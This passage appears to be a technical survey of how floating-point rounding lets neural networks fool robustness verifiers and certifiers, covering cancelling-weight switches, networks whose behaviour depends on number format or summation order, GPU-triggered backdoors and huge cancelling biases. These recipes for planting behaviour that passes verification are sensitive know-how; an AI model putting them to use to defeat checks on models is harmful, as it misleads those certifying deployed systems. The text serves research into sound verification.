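Zombori and colleagues propose a simple defence: change every weight and bias by a tiny random proportion before verification. With a proportion of up to 10^-9, the two weights of size 10^17 no longer cancel but leave a remainder of the order of 10^8, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The 1 is negligible by comparison. If the remainder is negative, C is always 0 and the switch is permanently off. If it is positive, C is very large for every x below 0.5, and the solver can no longer round it away.

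MIPVerify with Gurobi detected the original behaviour in every perturbed small network that kept it. The defence did not always work for the digit classifier. The table covers perturbations that left the switch working, so the correct figure in each row is 100%.

| Largest relative change to a weight | Test images for which MIPVerify found a counterexample |
|---|---|
| none | 4.38% |
| 10^-3 | 75.85% |
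| 10^-6 | 91.03% |
| 10^-9 | 98.3% |

The perturbation does almost no harm to an honest supplier's network. Changes of up to 10^-6 to the original classifier affected neither its accuracy nor MIPVerify's verdict on any test image. Zombori and colleagues suggest approving the perturbed network rather than the unperturbed one, because half of all perturbations disable the switch, and a clean result for a network with a disabled switch does not apply to the version in which the switch still works.

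Even in the best row, 1.7% of the images receive false certificates, and the method provides no bound on the solver's errors. The defence works because this attack depends on two huge numbers cancelling exactly. Jia and Rinard's attack does not, so an attacker could use it just as well on the perturbed network. Zombori and colleagues present the defence as a remedy for their own attack only, and conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible.

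### Why pure bound propagation was not misled

Szász and colleagues tried the network again in 2025 on ten verifier configurations, and it still misled some of them, but not those that relied on bound propagation alone. Bound propagation establishes that B lies between 0 and 1, so the largest possible input to C is 10^17 − 10^17 + 1. Adding the terms in this order gives the correct bound, 1. If the verifier adds the 1 earlier but rounds upper bounds up, as interval arithmetic requires, then 10^17 + 1 becomes 10^17 + 16 and the final bound is 16. This bound is too loose, but it is still above 1/3, so the verifier cannot rule out the first class and does not certify the region. A MILP solver that rounds to nearest lacks this protection because its error can go in either direction.

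Zombori and colleagues' preliminary tests fit this explanation. ReluVal, a complete verifier that splits the input region and propagates symbolic intervals, detected the counterexample in every setting they tried. Its successor Neurify, which also solves linear programs to gain speed, failed on the small network when the region was large. Neurify also declared safe all 1,000 images it processed with the altered digit classifier, although undefined values among its bounds suggest that a programming error may have contributed.

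RefinePoly combines DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method designed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic, with an MILP solver. It falsely certified 33 of 980 images and could not decide the other 947. The solver, added to make the verifier more precise, evidently made it unsound. Nnenum, which propagates geometric sets through the network rather than using intervals or an MILP encoding, falsely certified 180 of the 980.

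Even ReluVal may have succeeded partly because of how this attack was designed. Zombori and colleagues inspected its code and found that it widens its intervals by a fixed constant instead of rounding each bound outwards, and that it does not handle the coefficients of its symbolic expressions reliably. They expect that someone could build a network to exploit these weaknesses.

### What exact rational solving would repair

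A solver that calculates with exact fractions would not lose the 1. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) introduced an exact mode for the open-source solver SCIP. This mode solves MILP problems with rational coefficients without rounding errors or tolerances, and can write out a proof that independent programs can check.

Every finite floating-point weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so MIPVerify's encoding could pass a network to an exact solver without altering it. MIPVerify would also have to compute the bounds l and u safely, because a wrong bound can remove a ReLU from the problem before the solver starts. With an exact solver and safe bounds, it would correctly report that Zombori and colleagues' network is not robust.

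These repairs would not cover the deployed model's own rounding. Zombori and colleagues point out that if the verifier computes more precisely than the network, an attacker can reverse the trick and put the rounding error in the network. Consider a neuron that adds three terms from left to right in float64:

10^17·z + 1 − 10^17·z.

In real arithmetic the sum is 1 for every z, and an exact solver would prove this. But the deployed program computes 1 when z = 0 and 0 when z = 1. If a network uses this sum as a switch, an exact proof could therefore show that its answer is constant even though the deployed program gives two different answers.

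To cover such cases, the constraints have to describe the deployed computation, including its rounding. This is easier for quantised networks, which use integers instead of floating-point numbers. Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the bit-by-bit behaviour of such networks in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. Solving their encoding exactly would account for rounding in both the model and the verifier. For floating-point networks, Manino and colleagues instead gave the network's program code to general software verifiers, which can analyse each floating-point operation. Seven of the eight verifiers they tried left more than three-quarters of the 912 test problems undecided.

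## Networks that behave differently by precision and order of addition

An exact solver would have detected the problem in Zombori and colleagues' network, but its certificates would still apply to the real-arithmetic model, and the deployed model can behave very differently. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Szász and colleagues presented digit classifiers that, with the same weights, answer correctly on 98.11% of test images in one computing environment and on 0.11% in another.

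Szász and colleagues claim that bounds on the real-arithmetic output do not necessarily bound the output of a deployed program, even if the verifier's own arithmetic is correct. Rounding depends on the number format and the summation order, and the program may use an order that the verifier did not consider. If the order can change from run to run, a single input has a set of possible outputs. Szász and colleagues count a certificate as true only if every output in that set has the required property.

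### Why interval bounds can miss the computed sum

The proof adds only three numbers, 1, 1 and ω, where ω is 2^24 in float32 or 2^53 in float64. Just above ω, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so the format can represent ω and ω + 2 but not ω + 1.

Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic to compute (1 + 1) + ω. Both additions are exact, so its interval is the single point ω + 2, the exact sum in real arithmetic. A program that starts with ω first computes ω + 1, which rounds to ω. Adding the second 1 gives ω again, so the program returns ω, which is outside the verifier's interval.

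If a network then subtracts ω and 1 from this sum to get a margin, the verifier computes 1 and the program computes −1. A certificate based on the verifier's result is correct for the real-arithmetic model but false for the deployed one.

In the slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász (2025) compares three orders of adding the same numbers. The exact sum is ω + 2 for all three.

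| Order | Computed sum | Interval in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| (ω + 1) + 1 | ω | from ω to ω + 4 |
| (1 + ω) + 1 | ω | from ω to ω + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + ω | ω + 2 | exactly ω + 2 |

A verifier that used either of the first two orders would have produced an interval containing all three results. The third order is the most accurate, so its interval does not allow for the errors that the other orders make.

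Szász and colleagues state the general result in Proposition 6.2. If a program may add numbers in any order, then for some numbers and some order, interval arithmetic misses the program's output. This holds for every IEEE 754 rounding mode. Rounding down or towards zero also turns ω + 1 + 1 into ω, which is below the verifier's interval, while rounding up turns it into ω + 4, which is above the interval.

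Proposition 6.1 describes when interval arithmetic does work. The interval always contains the real-arithmetic sum. It also contains the computed sum if the verifier adds in the same order and format as the program. To see why, suppose the program is about to add x and y, and the verifier has shown that x lies between x_l and x_u and y between y_l and y_u. Because rounding is monotone,

round down(x_l + y_l) ≤ round(x + y) ≤ round up(x_u + y_u).

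The program's next result therefore lies in the verifier's next interval, and the same holds for every later addition. If a program always adds in the same order, a verifier can bound its sums correctly by using that order and the program's floating-point format.

More sophisticated bound propagation has the same weakness. DeepPoly and CROWN propagate formulas instead of plain intervals to track neurons that depend on the same inputs. A sum of constants has no such dependencies, so the formula is just the sum, and the verifier evaluates it in its own order, which may differ from the network's.

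DeepZ, which represents sets of values as geometric shapes called zonotopes, also widens its bounds by small error terms to allow for rounding. Szász and colleagues show that this can fail when a network sums nine 1s and ω. A program that starts with ω loses all nine 1s to rounding and returns ω. If the verifier adds the 1s first, its lower bound stays above ω even after the widening.

### Looking for the worst order

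If a program may use several orders, a verifier could look for the one that gives the lowest result and compute its lower bound in that order. By Proposition 6.1, this bound would hold for all the other orders. But there are 4,862 ways to bracket a sum of ten numbers, even without rearranging them, and a neuron may add hundreds.

Proposition 6.3 shows that adding the largest numbers first does not always give the lowest result, even though this order can lose the small numbers to rounding. If a program adds three copies of 1.25 to ω one at a time, each addition rounds up to the next representable number, and the sum is ω + 6. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 3.75 and then ω + 4.

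Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order of addition that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, which would make an efficient method for long sums unlikely. They cite a 2000 result by Kao and Wang, who proved that a very similar problem, finding the order that minimises the worst-case error, is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs.

A program can still search for bad orders of addition, though it isn't guaranteed to find the worst. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu and colleagues search with the gradient-based methods normally used to train a network's weights. They tested a graph neural network, which classifies the nodes of a graph by adding up information from their neighbours. On one set of slightly altered inputs, an average of 316 out of 500 classifications stayed the same across 10,000 repeated runs,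 but only 298 did when the search chose the orders. The repeated runs evidently missed some harmful orders, and the search may have missed others.

A verifier can still be sound without finding the worst order, because Jeannerod and Rump's bound on the error of a sum holds for every order. For 1, 1 and ω in float32, the bound allows an error of slightly more than 2, so it covers the result ω, whose error is 2. Verifiers designed to cover rounding can use bounds of this kind, although their results will be somewhat looser. If the conjecture is right, the tightest possible bounds cannot be computed efficiently, but looser sound bounds still can be.

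### How format and order become visible in a neuron

To turn the theory into an attack, Szász and colleagues use a neuron whose inputs are all 1, so its weighted sum is the sum of its weights and bias. Adding the terms 2^24, 1 and −2^24 from left to right gives an output of 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, so an observer can tell from the output which of the two formats was used.

Rounding can also reveal the number format in ordinary use. To help models diagnose their own computation, Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, gave two language models an extra token whose stored values round differently in each of nine formats, and added neurons trained to report the result. On the processor used for calibration, the models correctly identified their format in 99.9% and 98.9% of trials. The method left accuracy on a mathematics test essentially unchanged.

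Szász and colleagues designed three other sums to reveal the order of addition. The last two columns show the result of adding from left to right and which outputs make the network misbehave.

| Name | Terms | Left to right | Misbehaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order1 | four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 0 | any positive output |
| Order2 | 512 times 1/256, then ω, then −ω | 2 | 0 |
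| Order3 | 512 times 1, then ω, then −ω | 512 | 0 |

In Order1, the running total reaches ω just before each 1 is added, so left-to-right addition loses all fifteen 1s. Many other orders preserve at least one. In left-to-right interval arithmetic, the upper bound rounds up whenever a 1 is added, so it grows by 2 in each repetition and ends at 30. The final interval, from 0 to 30, includes every whole number that another order could produce.

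Order2 is harder for a verifier because left-to-right addition is exact, so the interval is the single point 2. If the program adds ω in the first half of the weights and the bias, −ω, last, the output is 0. The terms before ω add up to at most 1, and rounding drops them when ω is added, then drops each later 1/256 as well. Interval arithmetic would include this 0 for any order of the weights that does not put ω at the end, because it rounds lower bounds down.

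Order3 reaches 0 under far fewer orders of addition. If a program adds the terms one at a time and the bias last, the total can reach 0 only if ω is the first or second term. If two 1s come before ω, the total becomes ω + 2, and the excess remains through the later additions. In a random order of the 513 weights, ω is in one of the first two places about 0.4% of the time, so a verifier that tries only a few orders will almost certainly miss the ones that give 0.

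Szász and colleagues used Zombori and colleagues' method to connect each of these neurons to a digit classifier, so that certain outputs from the neuron shift all the class scores by one place.

### Accuracy in eight environments

Szász and colleagues modified the digit classifier that Zombori and colleagues had also attacked, which has an accuracy of 98.11%. They made two versions whose behavior depends on the number format. The first had an accuracy of 0.11% in float32 and 98.11% in float64, and the second had these figures reversed. The lower accuracy is slightly above zero because shifting the scores happens to correct a few images that the original classifier gets wrong.

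They tested the versions that depend on the order of addition on a single desktop computer with an AMD processor and an Nvidia graphics card. They ran each network in eight environments, which differed in the hardware (CPU or GPU), the library (PyTorch or Flux, a Julia library) and the batch size (the number of images processed together). The table lists the environments in which the accuracy fell to 0.11%. In all the others it stayed at 98.11%.

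| Network | Failures at batch size 1 | Failures at batch size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Order1 | PyTorch on CPU, PyTorch on GPU, Flux on GPU | PyTorch on CPU, Flux on CPU |
| Order2 | Flux on GPU | none |
| Order3 | none | none |

Order1 misbehaved in five of the eight environments. In three of the four combinations of library and hardware, the batch size alone determined whether it misbehaved. Someone who tested the network in PyTorch on the GPU, ten images at a time, would see 98.11% accuracy. If they then deployed it on the same GPU to process one image at a time, it would get almost every answer wrong.

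Order3 never misbehaved. One likely reason is that libraries split long sums into blocks. The 1s in the blocks without ω add up to a larger number before being added to ω, so they are not lost to rounding. Adding the weights from back to front would produce the harmful 0, but Xie, Gao and colleagues write in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (2024) that no library uses that order because it uses the processor's cache poorly.

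Szász and colleagues nevertheless count a certificate for Order3 as an error. They argue that listing all the orders a complex environment might use is very hard, so a verifier should be prepared for every one. That is reasonable to expect of a verifier that claims to cover any environment. But nobody has shown a deployed program in which Order3 fails, so those certificates are weaker evidence than certificates for networks that failed in actual runs.

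### What ten verifier configurations certified

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. For the original classifier, the complete verifiers certified 97 of these images, DeepPoly 96 and DeepZ 94. The correct number for the altered networks was 0, because their faulty behaviour does not depend on the image.

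All ten configurations missed the attack that depends on the number format. Szász and colleagues tested the nine that compute in float64 on the network that fails in float32, and the one that computes in float32 on the other network. Each configuration certified between 94 and 97 images, treating the altered network as if it were the original.

| Verifier | Number format | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
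|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (three configurations), GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

Every configuration caught Order1, but MIPVerify and MN-BaB did so by luck, because the order in which they added the terms made the network misclassify even the unaltered images.

The four verifiers that detected Order2 are all part of the ERAN software package and use error terms to widen their intervals. Szász and colleagues suggest that the wider intervals could explain the detection, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. In float64, the error term for a number as large as ω is about 2, which is enough to bring the lower bound from 2 down to 0 or less if the verifier adds from left to right. In Order3, the same widening leaves the lower bound above 500, so the verifier rules out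 an output of 0. If the verifier calculates the widening for float64, it is also far too small for a float32 program. At 2^24 the widening is about 0.000000004, but the float32 program loses 1.

β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN ignore rounding errors in their own arithmetic, and MN-BaB only adds a small constant in some places, so there was already reason to doubt their certificates when the margin depends on rounding. The failures of DeepPoly and DeepZ are more informative, because their developers designed them to be sound under floating-point arithmetic. MIPVerify's first step also rounds its interval bounds outwards. These precautions kept the bounds valid for the model in real arithmetic, but not for the deployed model.

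The attack that depends on the number format is the easiest to prevent. A verifier can report which format its certificates apply to, and the user can check that the deployed program uses it. The user has less control over the summation order.

### Variation in ordinary software and hardware

PyTorch's developers do not promise a fixed order of addition. Their *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns that results may differ between releases, platforms, and a CPU and a GPU, even for identical inputs. It also warns that multiplying a batch of matrices can give slightly different results from multiplying them one at a time, which matches what Szász and colleagues saw when they changed the batch size.

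Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured how common such differences are. They ran trained image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory, all with the same version of the TensorFlow library. The same model and input produced up to 26 different sets of class scores.

On CPUs, results differed mainly because of the width of the vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The Intel and AMD processors produced five different results with two cores but only three with 16, because each of the 16 cores had too little work to use the widest instructions. Repeated runs on the same CPU always gave the same result.

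Results varied more on GPUs. Each of the 11 GPU platforms produced scores that no other platform did, and 39 of 99 outputs changed between runs on the same GPU. TensorFlow, like some other frameworks, chooses convolution algorithms by timing them. It tries each only once, so a brief delay can change the choice. In 33 runs on one Nvidia P100, TensorFlow used six sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

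On ordinary images, these differences rarely changed the answer. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, an image of a shirt scored 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. The researchers then searched for an input near the boundary between two classes. The network classified the new image as a shirt on the Intel processors, with a score of 0.50000011, but as a coat on the AMD processor.

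If a program uses atomic additions, each GPU thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order can also depend on the threads' timing. Xie and colleagues found no popular library that implements sums this way, but they studied only general-purpose sums and matrix products. Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that PyTorch Geometric, a library for graph neural networks, uses atomic additions by default.

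They also found that another program on the same GPU can influence the order of addition. By running carefully sized matrix multiplications in the background, they could push a simple linear classifier towards a chosen answer at least 82.7% of the time for inputs close enough to the boundary. They report that this lowered the accuracy of graph neural networks on slightly altered inputs by up to 4.6%. On unaltered inputs, the average number of correct answers fell only from 405 to 403 out of 500. Cloud providers often let several customers share a GPU, so such interference could also happen by accident.

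### Recovering the order a program uses

Proposition 6.2 assumes that the program may use any order, but many programs use only one on a given machine. If a verifier's developers knew that order, they could apply Proposition 6.1. Xie and colleagues built a tool, FPRev, that finds the order by testing. It uses the same effect as Szász and colleagues' neurons.

FPRev gives a summation routine a list of 1s with one entry replaced by a huge number M and another by −M. Any 1 that the routine adds to M or −M before the two cancel is lost, so the output is the number of 1s added after the cancellation. By moving M and −M to different positions, FPRev can work out the whole order of addition.

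Xie and colleagues compared the order of addition on three CPUs and three GPUs. NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, added plain lists of numbers in the same order on all three CPUs. For lists of 8 to 128 numbers, it kept eight running totals and combined them in pairs at the end. But when it multiplied an 8-by-8 matrix by a vector, it kept two running totals on two of the CPUs and one on the third. PyTorch's plain sums also followed the same order on all three GPUs, but its matrix products did not. Neural networks consist largely of matrix products, so a certificate that assumes one order may not hold on a different processor.

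For some hardware, knowing the order of addition is not enough. Recent Nvidia GPUs have matrix multiplication circuits called Tensor Cores. With 16-bit inputs, these align several terms with the largest, cut off the lowest bits, and add the terms in one step. Xie and colleagues found that the V100 adds 5 terms at a time, the A100 9 and the H100 17. The proof of Proposition 6.1 assumes that each step adds two numbers and rounds the result according to IEEE 754, so a verifier would need different rules for these sums.

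A network may also run at lower precision than the user expects. On recent Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch by default lets float32 convolutions use a faster mode called TensorFloat-32, which reads only the first 10 bits of each input's 23-bit fraction. A certificate for a float32 network would then describe a more precise computation than the one that runs. Users can turn this mode off.

A program can also make the result independent of the order of addition. *CertiSum* (2026) describes exact accumulation, in which the program keeps the running total in a register wide enough to avoid rounding and rounds only once, at the end. Xie and colleagues note that such order-independent methods are slow and rarely used in industry.

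Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that is sound for deployed models. They expect that one will have to make strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of addition. They acknowledge that weights as large as 2^24 or 2^53 make their altered networks easy to recognise, although an attacker could spread them over several layers. This kind of attack does not require huge weights. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) made small changes to ordinary vision models so that the answer for a chosen image depended on the GPU.

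## False certificates from Lipschitz-based certifiers

MIPVerify, CROWN and DeepPoly analyse the network again for every region. Lipschitz-based verifiers, which researchers usually call certifiers, do most of their computation once per network, when they calculate a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. They can then certify the region around an input x using only that limit and the scores at x. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports that certifying an input this way took about 8 milliseconds on a laptop, whatever the size of the network.

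Because it needs so little computation, the method works for much larger networks than MIPVerify can handle. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the larger one gave a correct and certified answer for 41.2% of images with ε = 36/255, or about 0.14. Here and in the other results for Lipschitz-based certifiers, ε is a Euclidean distance.

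### Comparing the margin with L·ε

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. For the margin m_j of the predicted class over a competing class j, this means

|m_j(x) − m_j(x′)| ≤ L_j·‖x − x′‖.

Within a distance ε of x, the margin can therefore fall by at most L_j·ε. The certifier issues a certificate if

m_j(x) > L_j·ε for every competing class j.

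If the margin is 2 and L is 5, for example, the network is robust at x for every ε below 0.4.

To find L_j, the certifier bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. For a layer with weight matrix W, it needs the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so it contributes a factor of 1. Biases have no effect, because both inputs receive the same bias and it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. In the last layer, the margin depends only on the difference between two rows of weights, w_top for the predicted class and w_j for its competitor. The result is

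L_j = ‖W_1‖·‖W_2‖·…·‖W_(n−1)‖·‖w_top − w_j‖.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that this product is usually so large after ordinary training that the certificates are useless. Developers therefore train networks to have a small L and large margins.

### Why the slack might absorb rounding

The product is usually an overestimate. It is exact only if the change that the first layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through the network. ReLUs that output zero reduce the effect of a change further.

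The share of images this leaves undecided varies. For an MNIST network with ε = 0.3, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of test images, and another 1.72% were neither certified nor successfully attacked by the methods they tried. For a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.141, Murray reports certificates for 46.12% of images and counterexamples for at least 33.4%, which leaves about a fifth undecided.

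This kind of slack stopped CROWN from certifying Jia and Rinard's dimmed images, and it can also protect Lipschitz-based certifiers from rounding errors. Suppose L is 5 but the margin near x changes at a rate of at most 2.5. With ε = 0.3, the certifier requires a margin above 1.5, although the margin can fall by only 0.75. At least 0.75 therefore remains, and a rounding error of 0.000001 in the scores is too small to remove it.

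But the slack shrinks in proportion to ε, while the rounding error stays about the same. With ε = 0.0000001, the guaranteed slack is only 0.00000025, and the same rounding error is four times as large. An attacker can therefore look for false certificates at very small ε, or modify the network to increase its rounding errors until they exceed the slack at an ordinary ε, and Murray did both. Rounding in the certifier can also remove the slack by making the computed L too small.

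### A Lipschitz constant of zero

In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced a widely used way of training networks for this check and published a certifier with it. Tobler and colleagues found that the certifier could compute an L of 0.

Their example has a single input x and two weights, t and −t, where t is 2^-126, or about 1.18 × 10^-38. The scores are t·x and −t·x, so the first class wins when x is positive and the second when x is negative. The margin changes at a rate of 2t, so the correct L is about 2.35 × 10^-38. The program probably returns 0 because it squares the weights to compute a norm. The square of 2t is about 5.5 × 10^-76, far below the smallest positive float32 number, so it rounds to 0.

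If L is 0, every positive margin passes the check for every ε. The program would certify x = 1 with ε = 1000, although x = −1 is 2 away and belongs to the other class. The certificate is false for both the real-arithmetic model and the deployed model.

Weights this small would be unusual in a trained network, but an attacker can make one layer's weights arbitrarily small by repeatedly halving them and doubling the weights in the next layer. If the network has no biases, it still computes the same function in real arithmetic.

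Tobler and colleagues used this trick on an MNIST network to expose a separate bug. The certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust with ε = 1.58, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The cause was a programming error, although Brau and colleagues cite the result when discussing floating-point arithmetic. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10^-9 to the length of a vector, which made the computed norm too small for layers with small weights. This bug and another, which caused the program to certify any input whose scores were all equal, would also have occurred in exact arithmetic.

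Even without these bugs, the program's use of the power method to compute spectral norms was unsafe. The method starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, so the ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ approaches the spectral norm from below. The program must stop after finitely many steps, so its estimate is usually slightly too low, which makes L too low as well.

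Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Each step replaces the matrix A with AᵀA, which squares its spectral norm. After k steps, the program takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the final matrix's spectral norm. It then takes k more square roots to undo the squaring, which also shrinks the overestimate. For a 128-by-128 matrix, the initial estimate can be up to 11.3 times the true norm, but after 11 steps it is at most about 0.12% too large.

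The new certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, and its code is proved to meet its specification. It calculates with exact fractions and, wherever it shortens a number, adds an allowance for the error. On the MNIST network with ε = 0.3, the share of images it certified was only 0.02 percentage points lower than the old program's. For the two-weight network, it computes an L of about 7.3 × 10^-12, which is a safe overestimate. This value is more than 10^26 times too large because the square-root routine stops when successive estimates differ by less than 10^-11.

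The newest networks avoid computing norms by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, so L is 1 for each layer. Hu and colleagues train such networks in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant bits. Their training method introduces small errors into the matrices, and they correct these errors after every pass through the data. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of L then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, including training. A 32-block network from Hu and colleagues performs 96 multiplications by supposedly orthogonal matrices. If each matrix stretched vectors by up to 0.1%, the true bound could be about 10% higher than the assumed one.

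### Radii that rounding makes too large

Even with the right formula, rounding can make a certified radius slightly too large. Jin and colleagues studied this with linear classifiers, which answer according to the sign of w·x + b. The spectral norm is simply ‖w‖, so the largest radius that the Lipschitz check can certify is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

This is exactly the distance from x to the boundary between the classes, so the check has no slack. If a program computes a radius R̃ even slightly larger than R, there may be a counterexample whose distance from x is between R and R̃.

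To find a false certificate, Jin and colleagues move x straight towards the boundary by a distance R̃. They then try many small variations of this change, shifting each component by up to two floating-point numbers in either direction. An attack succeeds if the classifier changes its answer and either the computed length of the change or the guaranteed upper bound on its length is at most R̃.

On random classifiers, the success rate by the computed length levels off near 50%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to rounding being about as likely to raise the radius as to lower it. In a separate float64 test, the computed radius was too large about half the time, with errors of around 10^-15. The search therefore succeeded almost every time there was an error to exploit.

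They also trained 45 linear classifiers to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits. Attacks succeeded on 44 of the classifiers, for up to 23.24% of test images, when the size of the change to an image was measured by its computed length. They succeeded on only 11, for at most 0.16% of images, when it was measured by the guaranteed bound on that length. Rounding in the measurement of distance may therefore have contributed to most of the successes under the computed length. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the length of the change was 333.6087764918924.

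Jin and colleagues also attacked neural networks certified by other methods. For each test image, they moved away from it in tiny steps until the network changed its answer, then ran a verifier to certify the original image for the distance they had moved. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden neuron. A MILP-based verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 on a conventionally trained network with 100 hidden neurons. They used only the computed length in these tests, so the figures don't show how many counterexamples would pass the stricter test.

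They also attacked randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz method, because after a suitable transformation, the probability of each answer has a Lipschitz constant that depends only on the amount of noise. The attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of certified images when the classifier used 100 noisy copies, but on 4.79% at the same noise level with 10,000. Using more copies does not reduce rounding errors in the radius, so many of the successes probably came from the random sampling. Smoothing certificates also allow a small probability of error, which Jin and colleagues set at 0.1%.

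Their remedy is to compute the radius with interval arithmetic and use the lower end of the interval. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to 0%. But the resulting radius is safe only for the model as evaluated in real arithmetic.

### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that their certifier has the same limitation. It calculates with exact fractions, but its specification describes a network that computes in real arithmetic. Murray, who helped write the certifier, later looked for cases in which its certificates were false for the deployed model, using networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

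Murray's first search, like Jia and Rinard's, is close to the boundary between two classes. It starts from a test image and uses a standard attack to find a nearby input that the network classifies differently. A binary search on the line between them then finds two inputs, x and x′, on opposite sides of the boundary, such that the certifier certifies x for a radius equal to the distance between x and x′. The search then moves x outwards as far as it can while the certificate remains false.

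It found 30 counterexamples for each network in each of float16, float32 and float64, so switching to a more precise format does not eliminate the problem. The float32 counterexamples had radii from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. Murray rechecked the distances and the certifier's comparisons in exact arithmetic, so the errors must come from rounding in the networks themselves.

The result shows that slack does not make the method sound for deployed models, but the radii are far too small to matter for ordinary images. Developers usually test these networks with ε between 0.141 and 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger. The largest float32 radius is about 1/2,000 of the step between adjacent pixel levels in an ordinary image file.

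The second search was closer to normal use. It started from every test image that the certifier had certified at the usual ε and looked for a counterexample among images with 256 levels per pixel. From each test image, it made up to five attempts of 200 steps, using a standard attack that follows the gradient of the network's scores. It found no counterexamples for the three networks as originally trained. Murray stresses that such a search can miss counterexamples, so this result does not prove the certificates true. However, Murray's rounding-aware certifier has since confirmed most of them for float32.

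### Biases that cancel in real arithmetic

To make the certifier fail on ordinary images, Murray changed only the biases. Every neuron in the last hidden layer receives the same huge bias B, and the output layer's biases subtract its effect again. If z is the list of weighted sums in the hidden layer, W is the output layer's weight matrix, and **1** is a list of ones, the scores become

W·(z + B·**1**) − W·(B·**1**) = W·z.

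B is so large that the ReLUs in this layer never output zero, which makes the layer linear, but the networks' accuracy hardly changes. L doesn't change, because it depends only on the weights. The certifier therefore issues almost the same certificates as before.

In float32, however, the sum z + B is rounded to a representable number. Near 1,000,000, these numbers are 0.0625 apart, about half a million times the spacing just above 1. Subtracting B later does not restore the digits of z lost to rounding. The output layer then adds many large terms, and each addition introduces its own rounding error.

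Murray ran the second search again on the modified networks:

| Network | ε | B | Spacing of float32 numbers near B | Certified test images with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 0.0625 | 24 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3,000,000 | 0.25 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4,000,000 | 0.25 | 370 |

The original networks had certificates for 9,574, 8,365 and 4,612 of the 10,000 test images in each set, so the attack refuted roughly 0.3%, 2% and 8% of the certificates. These percentages are minimums, since the search may have missed counterexamples. Comparing them does not reveal which network is the most vulnerable, because B differs between the networks.

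These counterexamples are more serious than those close to the boundary because the certified inputs are unaltered test images, the values of ε are the usual ones, and an attacker could save the counterexamples as ordinary image files without losing the changes that matter. However, the attacker needs control of the network, and biases in the millions are easy to notice. Running the network in float64 would reduce the rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million, although an attacker who expected this could choose a larger B.

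Tobler and colleagues' proof covers only networks without biases, so it never applied to the modified networks. But they describe adding biases to the specification as straightforward, and since biases do not affect L, the extended certifier would produce the same error.

### Why a larger L does not help

Increasing L cannot make it cover the rounded network, because that network's output changes in jumps and so is not a Lipschitz function of its input. Consider a program that computes 1 + x in float32. In real arithmetic, L is 1. If x is 2^-24, the exact sum lies halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds down to 1. For any larger x, however close, it rounds up to at least 1 + 2^-23. The output therefore jumps by at least 2^-23 over an arbitrarily small change in x, so no finite L is large enough.

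The program can receive only float32 inputs, which can't be arbitrarily close together, but the L required is still too large to be useful. The next float32 number after 2^-24 is only 2^-47 larger, and the output jumps by 2^-23. To cover this one addition, L would have to be 2^24, or about 17 million. A margin of 1 would then certify a radius of only about 0.00000006.

Tighter values of L that apply only near x fail for the same reason. Adding a separate allowance for rounding does work. If E is a bound on the error in the computed margin anywhere in the region, including at x, the check becomes

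computed margin at x > L·ε + 2E.

One E covers the difference between the computed and real-arithmetic margins at x, and the other covers it at x′. The Lipschitz bound applies only to the change in the real-arithmetic margin from x to x′. Murray's rounding-aware certifier uses this approach, with separate error bounds for x and for the rest of the region.

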